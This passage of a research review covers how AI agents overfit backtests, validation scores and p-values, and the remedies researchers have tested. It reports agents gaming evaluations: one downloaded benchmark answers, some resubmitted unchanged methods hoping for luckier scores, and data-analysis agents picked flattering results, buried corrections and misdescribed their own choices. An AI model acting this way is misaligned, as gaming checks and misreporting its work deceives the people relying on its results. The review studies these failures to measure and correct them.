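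The four models had very similar backtest results. The 20 best factors from each run had an average ratio between 3.67 and 3.93 in 2022–2023. On the later data, that average fell by 18% for gpt-6.1-sol and by 45% for muse-spark-1.3. The two models with the largest declines had also proposed candidates that were more alike. Their candidates' average correlations within a round were 0.54 and 0.62, compared with 0.31 and 0.37 for the other two models.

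The weaker models may have had less later success because they spent their later rounds making small changes to whatever had already scored well. In one run by deepseek-v4.1-flash, nearly all the later proposals changed the weights on the same three factors. If only luck were involved, similar trials should inflate the best score less than varied ones would. With only one run per model and report, the link between variety and later success is at most suggestive.

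Several differences may explain why Zhang and colleagues obtained better results than Gencay. Their agents had minute-by-minute data on trades and orders for most shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen, whereas Gencay's had only daily prices and volumes for large US companies. Their main score ignored trading costs, which Gencay deducted. Their agents were also given long instructions that included a warning not to chase the best backtest. The models' training data may also have included information about Chinese markets in 2024–2025.

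### When the model has read about the test period

Even when the test data is hidden from an agent, its language model may reproduce information about those months from its training data, as Llama did with Kodak's share price. Gencay's approved tools can't prevent this, because the information doesn't come from the data the agent receives. In his tests, any such information would have helped the agent, so it can't explain the agent's failures.

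*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared the agents' results in six months of 2021 with their results in the last six months of 2024, after the training data ended. The market rose by about 13% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second. In a separate test, GPT-4o and two other models answered questions about past share prices and market events with an average accuracy of more than 85%.

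The fall is consistent with memory but doesn't prove it. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents used the same model and traded in the same market, so they aren't five independent tests. The researchers also altered the news and prices given to each agent and found that 69% to 82% of its predictions stayed the same. They attribute this to memory, but an agent that ignores its inputs for any other reason would give the same result.

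How much look-ahead inflates a backtest seems to depend on the task. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a comparison between unrestricted language models and ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models each trained only on text published up to a certain year. A strategy using ChronoGPT-Instruct had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while two unrestricted models gave 1.53 and 1.76. At least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was therefore genuine. Another study in the survey found that look-ahead had only a modest effect on predictions of next-day returns from news.

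Simpler remedies are less reliable. According to the same survey, models told to ignore what they knew about later events still recalled them, and models could work out hidden company names and dates from small clues. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) relies on hiding such details for nine of its ten short test periods, because only one falls after its main model's training cutoff. The most dependable remedy is to test on data from after the model's training cutoff, but few studies do. In Zhang's audit, 50 of the 51 papers whose test period might overlap with the model's training data used none of the available controls.

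### A longer and wider retest

Early trading agents were also tested over very short periods and on very few shares. The FinMem and FinAgent papers each used six months of data and five or six companies, usually famous ones such as Tesla and Amazon. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a testing system called FINSABER and used it to run both agents on data from 2004 to 2024.

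The FinMem paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for Tesla over six months ending in April 2023. A rerun of the same test gave 0.93 with GPT-4o mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. Since the prices were the same, the difference must come from the model, the assumed costs, the settings or randomness in the agent's answers. Over the longer period, FinMem's ratio for Tesla was 0.64, about the same as the 0.63 from buying and holding the shares. For Netflix it was 0.29, compared with 0.62 for holding.

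Tesla and Netflix are also unfair choices, because researchers picked them after their prices had soared. FINSABER instead chooses shares from companies that were in the S&P 500 at the start of each test period, including those that later left the stock market. Only 48 of the 80 trading studies that Xia and colleagues surveyed report any control for this problem. When FINSABER chose five shares at random each time, holding them gave an average ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. When it chose shares for their recent gains, the average was 0.38 for holding them, 0.10 for FinAgent and 0.03 for FinMem.

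Neither agent earned a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's alpha was 6.6% a year when it traded shares with strong recent gains, but the p-value was 0.35, so it may have been due to chance. Both agents were too cautious when markets rose, and FinMem also traded far more often, which increased its costs. Their language models were probably trained on text about most of these years, which should have helped them, so the poor results are a more convincing check on the original papers. The results are weaker evidence about newer agents, because FINSABER tested only two systems and developers have since improved on the models both used.

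### Trading after the training cutoff

A forward test uses prices from after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have read about them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes DeepFund, in which nine models traded for 24 trading days while the S&P 500 fell by 6.9%, and only one made money. LiveTradeBench had 21 models trade for 50 days, and Bencsik and colleagues report that good scores on general benchmarks didn't predict good trading. In Alpha Arena, six models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 of real money, and most lost some of it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) calls such contests tournaments rather than measurement programmes.

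These tests avoid look-ahead but are too short to measure skill. The table applies the 1/√y rule to tests of several lengths. The last column gives the chance that a very good strategy, with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, earns less than the risk-free rate over the test.

| Length of test | Standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio | Chance that the good strategy does worse than cash |
|---|---|---|
| 24 trading days | 3.2 | 38% |
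| 43 trading days | 2.4 | 34% |
| 50 trading days | 2.2 | 33% |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 16% |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 2% |

A worthless strategy does worse than cash half the time, so a loss over 24 days hardly changes the odds that a strategy is good. The one winner in DeepFund is equally weak evidence, especially because the organisers could pick it out of the nine models only after the test. Even a one-year test, the median length in Zhang's audit, is too short to confirm most realistic strategies.

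The conclusions of short tests can also change with the test period. The first version of the StockBench benchmark reported that most models failed to beat buying and holding. The revised version reports that most succeeded, but against a buy-and-hold return of only 0.4%. In NextFund, another forward test, the ranking of the models changed from one quarter to the next, as it would if most of the differences were due to luck.

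Randomness in the agent adds to randomness in the market. Wang ran the same model twice on the same prices, changing only the random seed, and the two runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Each day in a live contest happens only once, so a gap of that size between two models could come from the seed alone. Running each model many times would average out the seed's effect, but every run would still cover the same few weeks of the same market.

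## Do machine-learning agents overfit their validation scores, and does limiting feedback help?

An agent that builds machine-learning models usually chooses between them by validation score, which measures how well a model does on examples it didn't train on. The agent may score hundreds of models on the same validation examples. In theory, using each score to decide what to try next can inflate the final score far more than picking the best model from a fixed list. Yet machine-learning researchers reused the same test data for years and seem to have overfit it very little. Agents have had more trouble, and the remedy depends on whether they are tuning their models to the validation examples or comparing models by scores that are too noisy.

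### Test sets that survived years of reuse

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, describe two studies from 2019 that looked for overfitting in heavily used test data. In the first, researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images long used to compare models. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old images mostly carried over. If those improvements had come from overfitting, most of the gains should have disappeared.

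The second study covered more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. During a competition, entrants can adjust their models in response to their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking uses separate data. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Large test sets explain part of this. With 50,000 examples and about 75% accuracy, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points, so the best of 1,000 independent and equally good models would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy. By contrast, the best of 1,000 worthless trading strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.46 on five years of data.

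Bertran and colleagues mention other possible reasons. Competing models tend to make similar predictions, so testing a thousand of them amounts to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. A test set is also harder to overfit when the task has many possible labels. However, they also cite a 2025 reanalysis of model tuning, which found that overfitting to validation data was common and usually mild, but sometimes left a tuned model worse than one with default settings.

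### How much agents lose by trusting validation scores

MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent earns a medal if its model's score on hidden test data would have earned one in the original contest. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) recounts 2025 experiments with an agent called AIRA-dojo. Its medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if it had submitted the candidate with the best test score rather than the best validation score. In the same experiments, an earlier agent called AIDE kept raising its validation scores over 24 hours while its test results levelled off and even fell slightly, which looked like overfitting.

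The 9 to 13 points measure regret, the loss from not picking the best candidate. They don't measure how far the validation score overstated the winner's quality. They also overstate what an agent could gain by choosing better, because the best test score is partly luck. If an agent had ten equally good models, and each test score had an independent error with a standard deviation of half a point, picking the model with the highest test score would appear to gain 0.77 points on average over picking at random, although the real gain would be zero.

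### Fixed data and outside scoring

Hambardzumyan's group, most of whom work at Meta, built a successor called AIRA2 to find out what had gone wrong. It uses eight workers, each with its own graphics processor, to revise and combine earlier solutions. Before the search starts, the system divides the labelled data into three parts:

- The workers train their models on 80% of the data.
- The system uses another 10% to score each solution during the search, and the workers see the scores but not the labels.
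- The system uses the last 10% only once the search is over, to choose which solution to submit.

A separate program scores every solution on the same split, so workers never report their own results. The competition's test data remain separate from all three parts.

The researchers then removed this arrangement and let the agents make their own splits and report their own scores, as earlier systems did. They ran both versions three times on each of 30 competitions. The results below are average percentile ranks, where 100 means first place on the human leaderboard.

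| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, scored outside the agent | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents' own splits and scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text reports smaller gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. Both sets of gains are large compared with the standard error of each average, which is about four points. The fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is far too small to count as a real decline, so the averages show only that the version without fixed scoring stopped improving.

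Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, shifting evaluation caused the decline that earlier researchers had attributed to overfitting. When the system chose its submission by the 10% used for scoring, test results kept improving as the search went on. They should have steadily worsened if the agents had been tuning their solutions to that 10%. The results were also nearly as good as when the system chose by the unseen 10%. After 24 hours, the system's choice was still about four percentile points below the best available solution.

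Their conclusion uses "overfitting" narrowly, to mean that a solution has learned the quirks of particular examples. This excludes cases where an agent picks a solution because its validation split happened to be easy. A fixed split reduces that problem because every solution is scored on the same examples. The scores may all be too high, but as with correlated trading strategies, the shared error doesn't affect which one ranks first.

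The experiment can't show which part of the arrangement mattered most, because the researchers removed the fixed split, the hidden labels and the outside scoring together. Outside scoring also catches faults unrelated to sampling. In one competition, an agent's code stored the correct answers as words but set up the scoring function for numbers, so the function returned an error of zero for any predictions. A search that uses such a score to choose between solutions will rate this one as perfect and never replace it.

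Hiding the labels doesn't help if the answers are available elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. When they audited the code, they found that the agent had used clean methods on only six. On a set of questions about financial reports, it had downloaded the answers from a public repository and scored 100%, compared with a previous best of 78%.

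### Candidates from one session or from many

If inconsistent validation is the problem, an agent that works in a single long session should choose better than one that has to compare separate attempts. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) measured this in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, a study of harnesses, the software that runs a language model and organises its search. They gave the same model 24 hours on each of 29 competitions, then compared the submission that scored best in validation to the one that scored best on the test.

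| How the candidates were made | Percentile of the agent's choice | Percentile of the best candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Each attempt builds on the latest | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Each attempt builds on the best so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Attempts build on both high-scoring and less explored candidates | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

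Independent attempts produced a best candidate almost as good as the long session's, but the agent was much worse at identifying it. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gaps, 0.8 to 3.2 and 4.3 to 9.6, don't overlap. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that scores from independent attempts aren't comparable because the agent designs a new validation split for each attempt, whereas it can use one split throughout a long session. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't vary the number of splits separately from the number of submissions.

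Adding agents can also make the choice harder. In a test on 14 competitions, the gap was 2.8 points for a single session, 4.0 for three parallel sessions, and 9.7 for three sessions that could message each other. The messaging agents' best candidate was about as good as the single agent's, but their final choice was 7.6 points worse.

The researchers also tried to shrink the gap for independent attempts, this time with 12 hours per competition. Without any changes, the gap was 5.4 points. Starting every attempt from a shared baseline with a careful validation split cut it to 2.0, but only because the best candidate's percentile fell from 68.0 to 63.3. The agent's final choice was also slightly worse than before. Written rules about validation cut the gap to 3.8, and a fixed hidden validation set cut it to 4.5.

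The hidden set's small effect seems to conflict with the large gains from AIRA2's evaluation. One possible reason is that AIRA2 used scores throughout the search to decide which solutions to build on, so bad scores could do more harm than in the independent attempts, which used scores only for the final choice. The hidden set also left less data for training. But the confidence intervals for the final choices overlap for all four versions, and Brilliantov and colleagues caution that they ran too few tests to draw strong conclusions about the fixes.

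### Two ways to make a holdout last

AIRA2's workers still see an exact score for every solution, which they could in principle use to learn about the hidden examples. Researchers have designed two algorithms that limit this by giving less informative replies. Dwork and colleagues, whose simulation with random labels showed how badly holdout reuse can go wrong, also proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout, or Thresholdout. The agent submits each model to a program that has both the training data and the holdout, and the program does the following:

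1. It scores the model on the training data and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference between the two scores with a threshold, adding random noise so that the result doesn't depend too closely on any one example.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training score.
4. If the difference is above it, the program returns the holdout score plus some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
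5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If the threshold is four points, an agent whose model scores 80% in training and 79% on the holdout will probably get the reply "80%" and learn only that the two scores roughly agree. If the model scores 95% in training and 78% on the holdout, the agent will get a reply near 78% and use up one unit of the budget.

With high probability, every reply is within a chosen tolerance of the model's true score, even if the agent bases each model on all the earlier replies. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the number of checks and roughly with the square root of the budget. An agent can therefore make very many checks, provided few of them uncover overfitting. In the simulation with random labels, the final classifier's holdout score stayed close to its true accuracy of 50% instead of rising above 63%. Thresholdout is less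 useful for models that fit their training data almost perfectly, because nearly every check uses up some of the budget.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder in 2015 for competition leaderboards. It updates the best score only when a new model beats it by more than a set step, and it rounds the new score before publishing it. With a step of one point and a best score of 80%, a model that scores 80.6% leaves the leaderboard unchanged, and one that scores 81.3% raises it to 81%.

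The Ladder guarantees that the leaderboard score stays close to the true score of the best model submitted so far. With k submissions and n examples, the error is at most proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions therefore matters very little, but halving the error takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times as many for a single model chosen in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover models that failed to improve on the best, because the Ladder reveals almost nothing about them. That also protects it against an agent that submits many random models and combines those that did slightly better than chance, because once a decent model is on the leaderboard, all the random ones get the same reply.

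### One bit of feedback per model

Bertran and colleagues tested a stricter version of the Ladder on agents that used Anthropic's Claude Opus. After each submission, the agent learned only whether its new model had beaten the best so far, which is one bit of information. The eight datasets covered tasks ranging from predicting incomes in census records to training a small language model. On all eight, agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw exact scores, when tested on holdout data that neither group could use.

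The agents didn't need exact scores, probably because they were often choosing between quite different approaches, and the better one scored much higher. If the candidates differed by less than the error in their scores, a reply of "improved" would often be wrong. This variant has no minimum step, so even a trivial gain counts as an improvement.

Limited feedback also makes it possible to calculate how far the agent could have overfitted. For a model chosen in advance, the chance that its accuracy on n validation examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality. As with the tree of everything an agent might have tried, each possible sequence of replies leads to one model on a list fixed in advance, so we can add up the chances that any of them has a misleading score. If N models are possible and we accept a total failure probability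 of δ, the error is at most:

ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

In the worked case, an agent may submit 50 models and must stop after seven improvements. The validation set has 5,000 examples. The researchers want all seven intervals to hold with 95% probability, so each one gets a δ of 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to compare it with. The next six improvements could occur at any six of the remaining 49 submissions.

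| Improvement | Possible sequences of replies | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Having nearly 14 million possible models only doubles the allowed error because N is inside a logarithm. If the agent had seen exact scores, each score could have taken 5,001 values, and the same argument would allow an error of just over 20 points. The argument can't rule out that much overfitting, but it doesn't show that it would happen.

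For accuracies far from 50%, Bertran and colleagues use a tighter formula. On CIFAR-10, where the last model scored 94%, it gives an interval from about 91.4% to 95.9%. Across the five classification datasets, validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points, within the calculated bounds. An operator has to set the limits on submissions and improvements before the search, because choosing them afterwards to get a narrower interval would invalidate the calculation.

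### Can another agent reproduce the result from a short prompt?

An operator can't apply one-bit feedback to a search that has already finished. For that case, Bertran and colleagues propose giving a fresh agent a short description of the winning strategy and checking whether it gets equally good results. Someone who knows machine learning can build a good model from a few details, such as its type, size and learning rate. If the fresh agent does equally well, the strategy probably didn't depend on the peculiarities of the 5,000 validation examples, because a few dozen words can't contain them.

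The test uses three agents. An explorer searches for good models and sees their exact validation scores. A compressor then reads the explorer's notes and code and writes a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A reproducer gets only this prompt, the training data and some basic code, with no access to the validation data or the explorer's work.

The researchers did this for all 41 models that had set a new best score during the eight searches. With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it in 38 cases. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In a separate test with the language model, performance held up with prompts as short as 16 tokens and fell sharply at eight, when the prompt no longer included details such as how many examples to process at a time.

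Reproducers with an empty prompt generally did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the prompts did carry useful information. But the 5% margin makes the test easy to pass on some datasets. With no prompt, agents reached 91.1% accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences and 79.2% at predicting incomes, both within 5% of the one-bit searches' final scores of 94.3% and 81.9%. The gene dataset is a better test, because agents scored 61.8% with an empty prompt and the one-bit search ended at 74.9%.

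The formula for one-bit feedback also applies to prompts, with N as the number of possible prompts. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the error with 5,000 examples could be as large as 19 points. Far fewer prompts are sensible, but nobody has worked out how to count them. So although successful reproduction is good evidence that a strategy is sound, it gives no useful limit on the error. The 19-point limit also applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

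### Agents told to overfit

If this reasoning is right, a result that depends on the validation examples shouldn't survive compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and labels and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. On several datasets, the researchers also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set, to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or by making some labels wrong. The explorers soon began training on the validation data.

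The explorers set 102 new best scores. The researchers counted 38 of these as overfitted because the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. They then asked reproducers to match each result from a 128-token prompt, and counted a failure when the explorer's score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

| | Failed to reproduce | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 38 | 0 |
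| Not overfitted | 6 | 58 |

The test flagged all 38 overfitted results and 6 of the 64 others. The reproducers' scores mostly followed the explorers' holdout scores, because a reproducer told to train on validation data had no validation data to use.

Because of its 5% margin, the test can miss milder overfitting. A model whose validation score is 3% too high would normally pass, and a search that picks the luckiest of many candidates may produce an error of about that size. Reproduction also cannot detect leakage when the second agent has the same leaked data. Gencay's planted trading rule, which had access to the next day's return, takes only a few words to describe, so a second agent with the same data would reproduce its success.

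### When new data differ from the old

The guarantees of Thresholdout and both versions of the Ladder assume that the holdout examples are independent draws from one fixed population, and that the model will face the same population later. In the worked case, the seventh model's accuracy is within 4.7 points of what it would be on an unlimited supply of similar examples, but the calculation doesn't cover examples of a different kind. The image retests suggest that such a difference can easily matter, since accuracy fell even on new images that researchers had collected by the original procedures.

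The assumption often fails when outcomes arrive late. Customers, competitors and prices can change between the search and the outcome, and the agent's own actions may contribute. On Everesteer's trading platform, models that scored well in the practice year tended to score badly in later years. One-bit feedback could have stopped agents from fitting chance patterns in that year's data, but it would still have steered them towards whatever worked in an unusual year.

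Data collected over time also contain fewer independent examples than they seem to. If an agent predicts returns over the next 20 trading days, 5,000 daily predictions cover about 20 years but only about 250 separate periods. Using 250 examples instead of 5,000 in the formula raises the largest error at the seventh improvement from 4.7 points to 21. A signal that predicts the market's direction correctly 53% of the time could be valuable, but both error limits are too wide to distinguish it from a coin toss.

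For outcomes like these, limiting feedback can still reduce overfitting to the past, but the operator needs separate evidence that the past is a good guide to the future. Holding back data from the most recent period gives some evidence, as does testing a candidate on a different measure from the one the agent optimised.

### Gains on measures the agents didn't optimise

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used measures of this second kind to check agents' research on AI safety. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. One was sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and proposing about 150 methods between them.

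The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Each benchmark was scored on a linear scale from 0% for the untrained model's result to 100% for a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean, which multiplies the benchmark scores together and takes the root. A method that scores 50% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore can't make up for a lack of progress on one benchmark by doing very well on another. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test examples.

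The researchers also kept one benchmark secret for each behaviour. In all ten cases, the method that scored best on the known benchmarks beat the untrained model on the secret one. If the methods had no effect, the chance of ten wins would be about 1 in 1,000. This is strong evidence that the methods work, but beating an untrained model is a weak test, and the gains could still be smaller than on the benchmarks the agents optimised.

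Chen and colleagues next picked the method with the best score on the secret benchmark from the leading methods for each behaviour. Because they had now used that benchmark to choose methods, they needed another test. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model converses with another to try to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used.

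Using several benchmarks seems to have been important, because when the agents optimised only one, the gains didn't carry over to other measures. Even with several, a better score didn't guarantee a better Petri result. In two extra searches, the researchers required methods to be novel, and the winners scored at least as well as before on the known benchmarks. On Petri, the new method for reducing power seeking did much better than the old one, but the new method for reducing sycophancy did worse.

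In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the result is less convincing evidence of generalisation. All these measures are proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and the researchers haven't tested whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks.

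The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours for which humans had proposed any. But each human idea was a single attempt that its author couldn't revise, while the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' figure upwards and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

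Some agents deliberately tried to exploit this noise. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Hiding the test examples can't prevent such reruns, but an operator can remove the incentive by averaging each method's scores instead of keeping the highest.

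## Do data-analysis agents select flattering results, and can their claims be corrected?

An agent that analyses a scientific dataset usually judges its results by their p-values, but the real outcome is whether the finding holds up in later data. The usual 5% false-positive rate applies only to an analysis chosen before anyone saw the data, so it doesn't apply to one that an agent picked after running dozens.

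*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists regularly used coding agents. The paper tests how often such agents report false findings and presents a way to correct their p-values.

### Significant results from data with no effects

The researchers simulated 100 trials of an imaginary programme to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them assigned to the programme at random, and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers prompted the agent to explore the data as it saw fit, report "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

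| Model | Reports with a p-value of 0.05 or less | Median number of tests stated in those reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 |

Testing each outcome once at each date takes 18 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance about 60% of the time. The agents could also choose subgroups and control variables, which gave them many more ways to get a significant result. But the models that listed the most tests reported significant results least often, so the number of tests doesn't explain the differences between models.

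The individual tests were sound. In a related experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' saved programs on new data with no effect, and only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. A second sample would therefore have exposed nearly all the false findings. False findings also occurred with data from real studies. When the researchers took data from three published studies and shuffled the treatment or made one up, GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

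### A case simple enough to correct by hand

Suppose an agent can report analysis A or analysis B, and picks A with probability 1 − p, where p is A's p-value. It almost always picks A if p is close to 0 and almost never if p is close to 1. If A's true effect is zero, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent picks A half the time.

The chance that A is both significant at the 5% level and picked is the area under the line 1 − p from 0 to 0.05, which is 0.05 − 0.05²/2, or 0.04875. Dividing by the one-half chance of picking A gives 0.0975, so a nominal 5% test gives a false positive in 9.75% of the reports of A.

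For any other p-value, the same calculation gives a corrected value of 2p − p², so the original p-value must be below 0.0253 for the corrected one to be below 0.05. This formula is equivalent to the correction for picking the better of two independent tests, 1 − (1 − p)², although the agent here never compares the two p-values.

The correction can also be written as a ratio. When A's p-value is 0.05 or less, the agent picks A 97.5% of the time, compared with 50% overall. The ratio is 1.95, and 1.95 × 0.05 is 0.0975. In general:

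corrected p-value = p × (pick rate when the analysis looks at least this good) / (overall pick rate)

If the agent picks an analysis equally often whatever its result, the ratio is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

### Rerunning the agent to find its pick rates

Nobody can write down the rule by which a language model chooses an analysis, but anyone can run the model again. The replay correction of Gunsilius and colleagues estimates the pick rates as follows:

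1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports one analysis with its p-value, and saves a program that runs only that analysis.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, often a tenth of the original size.
3. The saved program calculates a p-value for each subsample. A subsample counts as favourable if its p-value is no higher than the original one.
4. Fresh copies of the agent, with the same prompt and no memory of the first run, analyse subsamples of both kinds.
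5. Each copy describes the analysis it chose. It then reads the original description and judges whether the two match.

The overall pick rate weights the rate on favourable subsamples by p and the rate on the others by 1 − p, because a share p of new datasets would be favourable if there were no effect.

Gunsilius and colleagues applied the method to data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. Its copies chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so the overall pick rate is 0.0252 × 12.6% + 0.9748 × 7.2%, or 7.3%. The rate on favourable subsamples is 1.72 times the overall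 rate, and multiplying the original p-value by this ratio gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because a limited number of reruns leaves some error, the researchers also calculated an upper limit for the corrected p-value. That limit was 0.052, so the finding is no longer significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Original p-value | Picked when favourable | Picked otherwise | Ratio | Corrected p-value |
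|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |

Luna's copies could measure employment in several ways, for example with or without managers. They chose each of the four main measures at least twice as often when it gave the lowest p-value as when it didn't. Sonnet chose almost the same analysis every time and usually refused to lead with the most compelling result, although in one run it said it had looked at about 30 results. It sometimes recognised the study, but disguising the data hardly changed its ratio. In the simulated employment programme, however, 74% of Sonnet's reports were false positives.

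### How well the correction works

The correction cut Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials with no effects, and from 97% to 5.9% in the altered real datasets. The corrected rates represent five and six false positives in about 100 datasets each, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. A separate simulation replaced the agent with a known selection rule, which made it possible to calculate the exact correction. With 100 reruns on each kind of subsample, the estimated correction led to the right decision in 98% of 400 datasets.

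The method treats a finding as unsupported if no copy picks the original analysis again. This happened in 19 of the 99 usable trials, so some of the protection comes from rejecting analyses too unusual for the agent to repeat.

The corrected agent also misses real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the corrected agent. When the increase was 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. Part of the gap arose because the agent sometimes reported an outcome that the programme hadn't affected. A researcher who already knows which analysis matters should therefore specify it in advance. The correction is more useful when the researcher wants the agent to explore.

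Reruns use the most resources, with up to 640 per dataset in the simulated trials and about 3,000 in the restaurant study. The researcher also has to fix the number of reruns beforehand, because adding more until the result passes would require a different kind of interval that allows for checking the result repeatedly.

### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Agents often correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. In the restaurant study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and used Holm's method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay correction gave 0.053.

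Holm's method requires a list of tests that is fixed before anyone sees the data and contains every analysis the agent might report. Sol's list depended on what it found. On subsamples of the same data, it listed from 6 to 194 tests. The reruns produced 129 different analyses, so a list of 26 was too short to be valid. Correcting for those 26 tests still meant that a result the replay correction left close to the 5% threshold was no longer significant. A trial ledger has the same limitation because it records what an agent ran on one dataset, but not what it would have run if the data had looked different.

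Agents also put their corrections where readers may miss them. Among the false positives in the simulated trials, Luna corrected 58% somewhere in its reports, and the other three models corrected nearly all. But no agent submitted the corrected p-value as its finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports, depending on the model, gave it in the opening.

Sol's corrections were also inconsistent. Gunsilius and colleagues collected 49 simulated trials that had a real effect and for which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of these trials and made no correction in the other nine. Its conclusions kept 30 of the 49 real effects, whereas a correction based on how Sol selected that analysis kept 39.

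An agent's account of its own search is no more reliable. In another test, Luna studied whether people in countries with more immigrants support welfare programmes less. It ran the same regression on six questions about welfare and led with the one on unemployment because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Yet in its log, Luna described the comparison as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Copies of Luna picked the same analysis on 15.8% of favourable subsamples and 6.4% of the others, and correcting for this difference raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The upper limit on the corrected p-value was still below 0.05, so the finding passed despite the selection.

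### What the correction assumes

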